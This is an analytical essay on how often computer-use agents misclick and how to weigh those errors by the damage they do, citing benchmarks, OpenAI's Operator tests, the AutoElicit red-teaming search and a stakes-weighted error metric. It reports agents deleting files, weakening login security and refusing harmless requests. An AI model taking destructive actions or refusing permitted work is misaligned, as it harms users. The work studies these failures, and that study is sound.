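Agents can also reduce grounding errors by clicking less. Many programs offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send them commands directly. On the invoice page, an agent with suitable access could use a command such as open_invoice(4471) to open an invoice and pay_invoice(4471) to pay it. An error of a few pixels can't turn one command into the other, and an access rule can allow the first while blocking the second. Jia and colleagues' tools for OSWorld work this way, and the agents that Jiang and colleagues found more resistant to moving layouts used the page's underlying code.

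Developers now test much office work without any clicking. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% on Toolathlon Verified, a set of 108 tasks in which agents can use more than 600 tools across 32 applications. It also reported results on AutomationBench, in which an agent sends commands to 47 business applications in a simulated company. The agent must find the right commands, follow the company's written policies, and ignore deliberate distractions.

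Opus 5 completed 26.0% of the AutomationBench tasks, and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents can fail often, and do damage, without misclicking. For instance, an agent might send pay_invoice(4417) when the user meant invoice 4471. GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files, which The Decoder reported, also happened through a faulty command.

An agent that clicks less has fewer chances to make a grounding error, but its remaining clicks are no more accurate. They may even be harder than average, because an agent with access to APIs still needs the screen for programs that don't offer one. Some of these are crowded professional programs like those in ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots. Developers also can't assume that every company will give an agent direct access to its systems.

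An agent can finish a task faster without clicking less. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could have saved that time by thinking more briefly or waiting less between steps, so we can't tell from the times how many clicks it made.

### Limits of the scores

Except for GPT-4o's, the commercial models' scores in the table come from their own developers, who had good reason to show them at their best. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses. Anthropic used maximum effort for its Mythos models and averaged five runs. An agent on a lower effort setting may miss more often. OpenAI also lists 87.3% for Claude Fable 5, but notes that this score comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. The score matches Anthropic's number for Mythos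 5, so it isn't a separate test of Fable 5.

Small details of the test can also affect results. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with tools, the model sometimes became confused because the copy of the screenshot in its file system had different dimensions from the one it first received. Anthropic changed the wording of the prompt and retested its earlier models.

Some of the remaining misses may be valid clicks. In one of Wang and Huang's examples, the model clicked the text label beside a radio button, outside the annotated box. In many programs, clicking the label also selects the button, but a still screenshot can't show whether it would have done so here. Faulty boxes matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the benchmark's boxes were wrong or too narrow, and each one turned a good click into a miss, they would account for about 32 of Astra's 115 misses. Faulty boxes could also hide errors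 by counting clicks that would have done nothing as correct.

For a safety decision, the bigger problem is still that the score doesn't measure damage. Astra's 115 misses could all have landed on empty screen or all on working controls. Wang and Huang show failures in which their system found the right group of controls but selected an area covering several neighbouring layer controls, alignment buttons or colour swatches. These examples were chosen for illustration, so they don't show how common the pattern is. If it is common, the remaining misses in better models could be more likely to press something than the wild misses of early models. In that case q would rise as p fell, and halving p would reduce harm by less than half.

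ScreenSpot-Pro is also a poor measure of how often agents miss in everyday use. Its tiny targets probably make the 7.3% miss rate too high for ordinary pages with large buttons, but its still images leave out errors caused by changing screens. And its 1,581 items are too few to establish the very low error rates that an agent making millions of clicks would need.

Even this imperfect record may not continue. In June 2026, Anthropic listed ScreenSpot-Pro among the tests it traditionally reports, and argued that newer tests built on realistic agentic tasks better reflect how professionals use models. In July, it assessed Opus 5's visual abilities on four other benchmarks, and its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covered the same four. One of them, OSWorld 2.0, involves using a computer but doesn't measure clicks separately.

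Developers have sensible reasons to move on from a benchmark once scores are high. But doing so weakens the argument that the public can watch the problem shrink, because developers decide which scores to publish. A developer could leave improving grounding to its product teams and still commit to measuring it for each release. The history of scores supports leaving improvement to product teams much more than it supports dropping the commitment to measure.

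### Better performance and safer behaviour

On OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 computer tasks with harmless instructions, agents that performed better on tasks were not correspondingly safer. This result is sometimes used against the idea that better models will solve the problem. People who want a limit can reasonably take it as a warning against substituting capability for safety testing.

But OS-BLIND is mainly about judgement. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the agent pays despite a note on the page showing that the invoice is fraudulent, it has made a planning error, even if it clicks the exact centre of "Pay now". Better grounding would make the agent more likely to complete that harmful payment. The results support testing whether agents recognise danger, but they provide little evidence on whether developers should set a maximum rate of misclicks.

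In OpenAI's own tests, bad outcomes fell proportionally more than missed clicks did. The tests used computer-use tasks that OpenAI had selected because they tended to provoke misbehaviour, and the rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits Astra's safer behaviour to a long-running programme of alignment research, so this drop also had causes besides greater capability.

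The two measures don't match closely when models from different developers are compared. If the Mythos score is used for Claude Fable 5, it missed 45% fewer ScreenSpot-Pro targets than Sol, but its rate of bad outcomes on OpenAI's test was only about a sixth lower, at 18.3% compared with 22.0%. When OpenAI ran Sol with Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's proposed actions, Sol's rate fell to 4.3% with no change in its ability to click.

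## What small error rates add up to over many actions and users

Even one unwanted payment in every 2,000 clicks, as on the invoice page, can add up to many, because an agent may act hundreds of times in one task and a popular agent carries out a great many tasks.

If h is the chance that one action causes harm, the chance that it causes none is 1 − h. A task of n actions is free of harm only if every action is. If the actions are independent of one another, their chances multiply to (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful misclick is

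P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

When n × h is small, P is very close to n × h, so doubling the number of actions in a task roughly doubles the risk.

### From one action to a whole task

*OSWorld 2.0* gives realistic values for n. Claude Opus 4.7, at its maximum thinking setting and taking one action at a time, averaged 318 tool calls per task. A tool call is a single request to the computer, such as a click, a keystroke or a command. Tasks in the original OSWorld took about 30 tool calls.

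The table applies the formula to several of these averages. The values of h are illustrative.

| Setup | Tool calls per task | P if h is 1 in 1,000 | P if h is 1 in 10,000 | P if h is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical agent, original OSWorld | about 30 | 3.0% | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| GPT-5.5, OSWorld 2.0 | 150 | 13.9% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action at a time | 191 | 17.4% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
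| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 318 | 27% | 3.1% | 0.32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions at a time | 482 | 38% | 4.7% | 0.48% |

Even at 1 in 100,000, Opus 4.7 would do harm in some 3,000 of every million tasks.

These figures count every tool call as a possible misclick, which is too pessimistic. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that clicks made up 27.4% of actions across the models it analysed, and terminal commands made up almost as much. If that share holds for Opus 4.7, its 318 calls include about 87 clicks. The chance of at least one harmful misclick per task is then 8.3% if h is 1 in 1,000, 0.9% if h is 1 in 10,000, and about 0.09% (870 tasks per million) if h is 1 in 100,000.

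Better models can reduce n as well as h. Taking one action at a time, Opus 4.8 needed 40% fewer calls than Opus 4.7 and completed more of the tasks. But *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), another test of long desktop tasks, reports that Claude Opus 5 sometimes carried on for more than 50 irrelevant steps in runs where it completed everything it had to do. If h is 1 in 1,000, 50 extra actions raise the risk by at most five percentage points.

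### Misclicks that come in groups

The formula assumes that every action has the same h, but a click beside "Pay now" is riskier than one in an empty text field. To allow for this, we can add up the risks of the individual actions, which gives nearly the same answer as the formula when those risks are small.

The assumption that errors are independent is a bigger problem, because a model that misjudges a screen once is likely to misjudge it again while the screen stays the same. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which studies how agents recover from errors, describes an agent that correctly opened the window for writing a post on a site called LockedIn, then typed without first putting the cursor in the text field. After seeing the result, it did the same thing again.

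Sending several actions at a time can also let one error cause others. Opus 4.8 made its 482 calls in 103 steps, an average of almost five actions for each new view of the screen. If the first click opens the wrong window, the remaining actions may land there before the model gets another view.

Grouping concentrates harmful misclicks in fewer tasks without changing their expected number, which is n × h per task. In a million tasks of 318 actions each, an h of 1 in 100,000 produces about 3,180 harmful misclicks. If they are independent, almost every one falls in a different task. If they always come in runs of five, they affect only 636 tasks, with five unwanted payments in each. The formula would then overstate how many users are harmed and understate the harm to each. P can't be higher than n × h, however the errors are linked.

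Many users can also hit the same error at once, because they run copies of the same model. If a widely used accounting site moves "Pay now" to a place where the model tends to misclick, many companies could make unwanted payments on the same day. A low average error rate over the year would not show this clustering.

### The nearest thing to a measured rate

Nobody appears to have published a measured h for a deployed computer-use agent. The closest figures come from OpenAI, which tested Operator without its safeguards before releasing it in January 2025. The test used 100 prompts that resembled tasks OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email.

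OpenAI counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order.

These rates are per task and cover mistakes of every kind. OpenAI doesn't say how many were misclicks. The wrong date on the reminder, for instance, could have come from clicking the neighbouring day in a calendar or from misreading the request.

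If each task took 30 actions, as in the original OSWorld, five serious errors in 100 tasks would be roughly one per 600 actions. OpenAI estimates that asking users for confirmation cut the risk by about 90%, which would lower the rate to about one per 6,000. Grounding errors make up an unknown share of both figures. The sample is also small, and five errors in 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11% per task. Operator in early 2025 was also a much weaker agent than current ones.

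### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a developer runs N trials and sees no harmful misclick. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare error may simply not have come up. If the rate is h, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − h)ᴺ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − h)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/N

Even a flawless run on ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 items would show only that the miss rate on such items is below about 0.19%. GPT-6 Astra missed about 115 of them.

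That limit also applies to p, the chance of a stray click, not to h. With the other values from the invoice page, a p of 0.19% gives an h of about 1 in 21,000. For tasks of 87 clicks, that would mean harm in roughly 4,100 of every million tasks, a rate that a perfect benchmark score couldn't rule out.

To show that h is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clicks with no harmful ones, or about 3,400 tasks at 87 clicks per task. Opus 4.7 cost about $36 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so the test would cost about $120,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

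Making those clicks representative is harder. Running OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks 32 times each would produce enough clicks, but they would be mostly on the same screens and would show little about users' own software. A new version of the model would also need a new test, since an upgrade can make clicking worse in some setups.

The grading has to be extremely reliable too. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined clicks that the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark counts as misses and judged whether they would have had the right result anyway. Some had landed on a part of the target that the annotator's box left out, and others on a second control that did the same thing. ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 items, is already a corrected version of the original ScreenSpot, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025).

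In the parts of the audit that included the strongest models, those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, about a fifth of the rejected clicks would have had the right result. The share was 2.9% in the parts that covered only models with 3 billion parameters. If about a fifth of recorded failures are false alarms, a developer testing for one error in 100,000 clicks would have to inspect every recorded failure by hand.

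### The comparison with driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars faced the same problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so they concluded that test-driving alone couldn't provide enough evidence.

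*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the RAND study, gives the study's benchmark for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/N rule, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. If one death occurred, it would need about 435 million miles.

Measuring how often something happens takes far less driving when it happens more often. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars would still have them. Bishop read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

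Ten years later, results from driverless fleets have largely confirmed this. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It still doesn't have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

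The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, checked part of this record independently. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. But in Austin, Clubic notes, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

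For computer-use agents, the counterpart of a crash could be any click on the wrong element, harmful or not. If these happen about once in 1,000 clicks, a developer can measure their rate with thousands of trials instead of hundreds of thousands. But the developer can estimate harm from that count only if they also know what share of wrong-element clicks do damage.

Waymo has had to report its driverless cars' crashes to the federal government since 2021. Even so, Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, as warning that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that a company's summary figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Developers of computer-use agents don't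 appear to publish even a summary count of misclicks.

### Searching for rare failures

Developers can look for rare harms deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoElicit, a system that searches for innocent instructions that lead an agent to do damage.

AutoElicit starts from ordinary OSWorld tasks. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly happen during a task and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models reject wordings that are unrealistic or that ask for the harm. This produced 361 initial rewordings from 66 tasks. An agent then carries out the reworded task on a real desktop system while language models assess its actions. If the agent does no harm, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

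In one case, the user wanted an account with restricted access, but the agent changed the login settings for the whole system and made it easier to attack.

The table shows how often the search succeeded when GPT-5 revised the wording. For Haiku and Operator, it includes only tasks that caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. For Opus, which is expensive to run, it covers a random sample of 120 starting points. A language model rated the severity.

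| Agent | Harm found, system tasks | High or critical severity | Harm found, tasks across several apps | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 10.1% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 13.2% | 67.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 15.0% | 86.7% | 15.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful results they checked. Jones and colleagues also gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm at least once. The search cost about $4 to $8 per starting point for Haiku.

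These percentages can't be used as values of P, because AutoElicit keeps changing the wording until something goes wrong. They also don't measure misclicks, because Jones and colleagues deliberately exclude grounding errors, such as an agent clicking "Delete" when it means to click "Save". They think such mistakes will probably disappear as capabilities improve. They identify grounding errors from the agent's written reasoning, but Operator doesn't provide any, so its results may include a few misclicks.

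A developer could still use the same method to look for misclicks by keeping the instruction fixed and varying the window size, zoom level and button spacing until the agent clicks the wrong button. To turn the findings into an error rate, the developer would also need to know how often each condition occurs in ordinary use.

Suppose one click in 1,000 happens in a crowded window with a delete button. The agent must do harm in fewer than 1% of those clicks for the window to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to h. Showing this takes about 300 clean trials instead of 300,000, but this works only for dangerous conditions that someone has thought of or the search has found.

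### Falling error rates and growing use

People who would leave grounding to better models can accept this arithmetic and reply that h keeps falling. If the error rate falls faster than use grows, total harm falls too.

Let U be the number of actions that all users' agents take in a month. The expected number of harmful misclicks is U × h. Between an earlier month (1) and a later one (2), the total falls if

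U₂ × h₂ < U₁ × h₁, or equivalently U₂/U₁ < h₁/h₂

In words, use has to grow by a smaller factor than the one by which the error rate shrinks.

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 3.2 times as many ScreenSpot-Pro targets as GPT-6 Astra. If h also fell by a factor of 3.2 and agents took twice as many actions, total harm would drop to about 63% of its earlier level. If instead there were twice as many users and each handed over tasks three times as long, the number of actions would grow sixfold and total harm would nearly double.

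The available figures on growth come mostly from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of people using its coding agent, Claude Code, doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and that the agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic has also reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. Coding agents work mainly through commands, so these figures don't show how fast the number of clicks is growing. Without that growth rate and a measured h, nobody can say whether the inequality holds.

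A falling p doesn't guarantee a falling h either. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields where mistakes do more harm. Stray clicks could therefore do damage more often even as they become rarer.

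Supporters of scaling can also question whether total harm is the right measure. Agents that do ten times as much work may cause more harm overall and still be the safer way to do each task. The risk per task matters most to a user deciding whether to hand over an invoice, while the total matters most to a bank that has to refund mistaken payments. A fixed limit on h protects the user but doesn't cap the bank's losses, which keep growing with use unless the limit becomes stricter.

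### Misclicks by people

People misclick too. In laboratory studies of pointing, participants click on targets as quickly and accurately as they can, and researchers conventionally treat an error rate of about 4% as normal. At that rate, a person would miss three or four times in 87 clicks. Ordinary office work isn't a speed test, so 4% is only a rough guide to how often people misclick at their desks.

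Comparing this 4% with Astra's 7.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro would be misleading because the targets are different. Miss rates also don't measure what happens after a miss. A person who hits the wrong button usually notices right away, whereas the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

Suppose a person misses 4% of clicks and stops or reverses 99.5% of the harmful ones, while an agent misses 1% but stops or reverses only 90%. If a quarter of stray clicks would do damage in both cases, the rate of uncorrected harm per click, h, is 1 in 20,000 for the person and 1 in 4,000 for the agent. The agent therefore does five times as much harm per click, even though it misses a quarter as often.

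## Weighing grounding errors by the damage they do

Click accuracy scores a missed click as zero whether it lands on empty screen or on "Pay now". Developers need to know what an agent's missed clicks hit before they can tell whether a more accurate agent is also safer.

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and explains it with the same two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now".

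### Where stray clicks land

Ten models each answered 16,164 instructions on five sets of screenshots, including ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, for a total of 161,640 predictions. A program called OmniParser-v2 then marked the icons and pieces of text on each screenshot. A stray click inside one of these regions counted as an element error, and any other stray click as a background error.

The researchers also separated near misses from far ones. A near miss falls inside a rectangle centred on the target, with three times its width and height. Around "Review details", this rectangle runs from 1060 to 1480 horizontally and from 784 to 892 vertically, so it contains all of "Pay now". The two distinctions give four types of error.

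| | Inside the rectangle | Outside the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| On another element | near-element, such as "Pay now" | far-element, such as a menu at the top of the page |
| On the background | near-background, such as the gap between the buttons | far-background, such as an empty margin |

On average across the ten models, element errors made up about 74% to 88% of all errors, depending on the dataset. The lowest share for any single model on any dataset was 64%.

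Screens are crowded, so some stray clicks would hit an element by accident. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a click at a random point off the target would hit another element. The median was between 22.7% and 39.3% for random clicks, depending on the dataset, and between 74.3% and 88.8% for the models. Crowding alone therefore doesn't explain why the models' missed clicks usually landed on another element.

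Far-element errors were the most common type throughout. Errors were at least 2.7 times as dense per unit of screen area close to the target as elsewhere, but the rest of the screen is far larger. A slip of a few pixels from "Review details" to "Pay now" is therefore not typical, and a developer who inspects only the controls next to a target will miss most of the elements that models hit by mistake.

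Some of these far errors may not be grounding errors in the strict sense. A model that clicks the "Review details" button of a different invoice may have misunderstood which button the instruction meant, then clicked exactly where it intended. Choi and colleagues would use the agent's written reasoning to distinguish such misunderstandings from grounding errors, but a benchmark that records only a point lacks that reasoning.

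Clicking the wrong element can also be harmless. OmniParser-v2 marks plain text as well as buttons, and clicking a heading usually does nothing. Two annotators confirmed that 92 of 100 clicks labelled as off-target were off-target. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, reviewed 500 element errors and judged that only the annotated target fitted the instruction in 94% of them. These checks support the finding that the clicks were wrong, but nobody checked whether the clicked regions did anything.

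The invoice example assumed that a quarter of stray clicks do damage (q = 25%). If 80% of stray clicks hit an element, about three in ten of those elements would have to be harmful for that assumption to hold. The share is probably lower on ordinary web pages, but no one has measured it.

All ten models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may fail differently. If GPT-6 Astra's misses followed the same pattern, between 85 and 101 of its roughly 115 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro would have hit the wrong element. OpenAI's announcement gives only the overall score.

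### Different models, the same wrong element

The models often made the same mistake. When at least two models missed the target, two or more chose the same wrong element in 55% to 79% of cases. When at least five missed, five or more chose the same wrong element in 13% to 28% of cases.

Some of this agreement may arise because developers often build grounding models on the same few open models. Wrong annotations would also produce agreement. If several models select the same button instead of the marked target, the annotator may have marked the wrong one. But the pattern is strong enough to suggest that some screens cause errors in most models of this size.

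This matters for safety because a company can't count on switching to another supplier's model to prevent dangerous misclicks. If one model tends to click "Pay now" by mistake, another may too. In that case, having a second model choose its own target and comparing the two choices would catch fewer errors than if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

Shared mistakes make tests easier to build. Test builders can run a few models on a screen, see which wrong elements the models click, and find out what each one does, without labeling everything on the page.

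### Accuracy can improve faster than safety

Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 screenshots on which two models had picked the same wrong element, and used Gemini to check that the annotated target was right. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to score the target higher than the wrong element, alongside the usual training on coordinates. Another method, ReClick, enlarges promising parts of the screenshot and compares up to four candidate clicks before choosing one.

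The counts below are the published ScreenSpot-Pro percentages converted into numbers of items. "Other misses" are background clicks and any answers without a usable location.

| Model | Hits | Element errors | Other misses | Share of misses that hit an element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 865 | 535 | 181 | 75% |
| With ConClick training | 1,044 | 479 | 58 | 89% |
| With ConClick training and ReClick | 1,144 | 409 | 28 | 94% |

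Total misses fell by 39%, but element errors fell by only 24%, even though the training specifically targeted them. If only element errors do damage, and a constant share of them is harmful, the damage also falls by 24%.

The same thing happened on the other two benchmarks in the comparison, although the changes were smaller. These results fit the suspicion that q rises as p falls because the first misses to disappear are those that would have hit nothing. But one model and one training method can't establish a general rule, and better models may also get better at avoiding the most dangerous elements.

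The more accurate of two models can be the worse choice. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-Libra-8B hit 54.84% of targets and UI-TARS-1.5-7B hit 49.65%, but GUI-Libra clicked a wrong element in 38.20% of all attempts, compared with 33.02% for UI-TARS. GUI-Libra would therefore do more damage overall if clicking a wrong element does, on average, more than about twice as much damage as any other miss.

Across nine existing models, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark developers quote most, was almost unrelated to the rate of element errors. The rank correlation was −0.12, where −1 would mean that the more accurate model always made fewer element errors. On the other two benchmarks the relationship was strong (−0.82 and −0.88), so accuracy on those is a reasonable guide to element errors.

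### A stakes-weighted error

A developer can build the damage into the score by giving each kind of miss a cost. For N clicks, the stakes-weighted error is

S = (1/N) × Σ w(intendedᵢ, hitᵢ)

where intendedᵢ is the element that click i should have hit, hitᵢ is what it did hit, and w is the cost of that combination. A correct click costs nothing. If every miss costs 1, S is simply the miss rate, so click accuracy is the special case in which all mistakes are equally bad.

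The damage from a misplaced click depends on both what the agent clicked and its intended target, because failing to press something can also do harm. A click on empty screen is usually harmless if the target was "Review details", but if the target was "Stop transfer", the transfer continues.

Suppose that a click on the background costs 0.1 and one that does something irreversible costs 100. Two hypothetical models each make 1,000 clicks.

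| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct clicks | 960 | 940 |
| Background clicks | 36 | 59 |
| Irreversible wrong clicks | 4 | 1 |
| Click accuracy | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Total cost | 36 × 0.1 + 4 × 100 = 403.6 | 59 × 0.1 + 1 × 100 = 105.9 |
| Stakes-weighted error, S | 0.404 | 0.106 |

Model A is more accurate, but its mistakes do almost four times as much damage as Model B's. Although the weights are invented and others would be reasonable, Model B does less damage whenever an irreversible click is weighted more than about eight times as heavily as a background click. Most people would surely consider an unwanted payment much worse than eight wasted clicks.

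A narrower scale can change the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, weight mistakes by severity for whole tasks. A language model looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and the worst violation in each task counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

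If 10% of tasks contain a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.95. On this scale, the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. If background clicks counted as mild violations, A would beat B with a lower total, 13 to 15.75, but B would win 1 to 4 if they didn't count.

Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models on airline customer-service tasks, where agents used software tools instead of clicking. The newest models broke markedly fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Supporters of capability scaling can fairly cite this as a case where severity-weighted safety improved along with the models, but it doesn't show that the same is true for misclicks.

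Weighting errors by damage also differs from measuring how far a click missed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) grades the severity of a miss as log(1 + d), where d is the distance from the target's centre divided by the square root of the target's area. On the invoice page, the click on "Pay now" at (1361, 840) gets a severity of about 0.8, while a click on an empty part of the page at (600, 300), which does nothing, gets about 2.6. Distance is useful for studying how a model goes wrong, but it doesn't measure the damage a click does.

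*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a related fault in agents themselves, "irreversibility blindness". An agent with this fault requires no more certainty to click "Confirm Delete" than to click "Next". The paper doesn't measure how common the fault is. But developers who train and choose agents by click accuracy don't reward them for taking more care with irreversible clicks.

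### What developers have counted

The closest thing to a published count of grounding errors by severity is still OpenAI's January 2025 test of Operator, its computer-use agent. In 100 tasks, Operator made eight easily reversed mistakes and five that were more serious, but OpenAI counted misclicks together with other mistakes.

If an easily reversed mistake counts as 1 unit of damage and a serious one as 100, the total is 508, and the five serious mistakes account for 500 of it. That total is very uncertain because there are so few serious mistakes. The 95% interval for their rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the expected damage per 100 tasks ranges from about 170 to 1,140, even if the count of minor mistakes is exact.

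The five also differ greatly from one another, so it is crude to give a wrong food item the same weight as a misdated medication reminder.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published six months later, covers Operator's successor. Its section on mistakes gives no new count by severity. It mainly reports how often the agent asked for confirmation, and adds that the agent passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. Eight passes in eight tests are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. No developer seems to have published a fuller count since.

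OpenAI evidently has much of what it would need to weigh grounding errors by the damage they do. Before releasing Operator, it sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, to decide which ones needed a safeguard. It could use the same categories to score mistakes.

### When the same button has different consequences

Critics of weighting can point out that a button's label doesn't determine the damage. A "Send" button looks the same whether the message is a lunch invitation or a confidential contract addressed to the wrong person. A benchmark that gives every "Send" button the same weight would misstate the damage in both cases.

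*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) shows that the effects of an action on a phone depend on many circumstances. In four workshops, 12 specialists helped classify these effects. They started with three levels of reversibility but concluded that these were too simple. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message only for a couple of minutes, and a customer can easily cancel an order only before it ships. Even a successful reversal can leave traces, such as an email that has already told a colleague about the change. The final classification also covers effects on other people and on the state of the system at the time.

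Language models can't yet reliably fill in these details. In 2024, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues asked several models to judge the impact of recorded actions and compared the answers with people's judgements. The models did moderately well on some categories, failed on the subtler ones, and tended to overestimate the impact. Newer models may do better.

Although the objection rules out a universal severity rating for each button, a benchmark doesn't need one. Its designers choose the screens, so they can know what is in the message and who will receive it, and can rate each case instead of giving "Send" a fixed rating. Broad severity classes are often enough, since the choice between models A and B depended only on whether an irreversible click was more than about eight times as bad as a background click. Where the designers can't agree between two classes, they can calculate the score under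 each and see whether the ranking changes.

### When a few errors decide the score

Heavy weights also make the score noisy, because it depends on a few events. Model A's 403.6 comes almost entirely from four clicks. The 95% interval for four events in 1,000 is about one to ten, so A's score could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,020, and B's from about 10 to 560.

A developer who replaces accuracy with a stakes-weighted error gets a more relevant measure, but a much less reliable one. If two equally dangerous models made five irreversible errors between them, one model would make at least four of the five in 37.5% of tests. The difference in their accuracy, 40 misses against 60, is much less likely to be due to chance. If the models really missed equally often, a gap that large would arise only about 4% of the time.

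If the true rates of irreversible errors are 0.4% for A and 0.1% for B, a developer needs roughly 4,300 clicks from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but ScreenSpot-Pro has only 1,581 items.

Choosing the screens deliberately helps more. Suppose irreversible controls appear on one screen in ten, so the models are ten times as likely to hit one on those screens as they are overall, at 4% and 1%. About 420 clicks on such screens would then be enough, and the developer could divide the results by ten to estimate the overall rate. The test has to include screens with a dangerous control anywhere on them, not only beside the target, because most element errors happen far from the target.

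Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. The stakes-weighted error is also an average. It counts one irreversible click as much as 1,000 background clicks, so the same score can come from either. Publishing the number of errors in each class, with intervals, would let readers tell which occurred and apply their own weights.

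### When doing nothing scores best

An agent that never clicks has a stakes-weighted error of zero. If developers select agents by this score alone, they will favour agents that stop whenever anything important is on the screen, and those agents will be of little use.

OpenAI accepted more needless refusals in Operator's first release to make it especially cautious about harmful requests. On a standard test of harmless requests, Operator refused 45% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. Those refusals concerned what users asked for, not where to click, but developers have the same incentive in both cases.

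One remedy is to penalize inaction. If each refusal to click adds a penalty of 0.5, an agent that refuses all 1,000 times totals 500 and ranks below both models. The penalty has to be high enough, because at 0.1 per refusal the same agent would total 100 and narrowly beat model B's 105.9. Setting it requires judging how much the user loses when a task goes undone, which depends on the task, as does the damage from a wrong click.

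The simpler remedy is to report usefulness separately. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark of 150 computer-use tasks, uses an automated judge to grade accuracy and safety separately. An idle agent would score high on safety and low on usefulness, and nobody would have to agree on how to weigh one against the other. A developer can require a minimum score on each.

### The labels a benchmark would need

To score damage, a benchmark would need to record what happens when an agent clicks outside the target's box.

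*Right Click, Wrong Box* describes a way to collect much of this automatically. A program opens a web page, clicks about a thousand points on it, and records the first of these results that applies to each click: the browser goes to another page, a new window opens, the page sends a request of a kind that normally changes data, a dialog appears, the visible page changes, or nothing happens. The program blocks new pages and data-changing requests before they take effect, so it can safely click "Delete" and still detect that the button would have done something.

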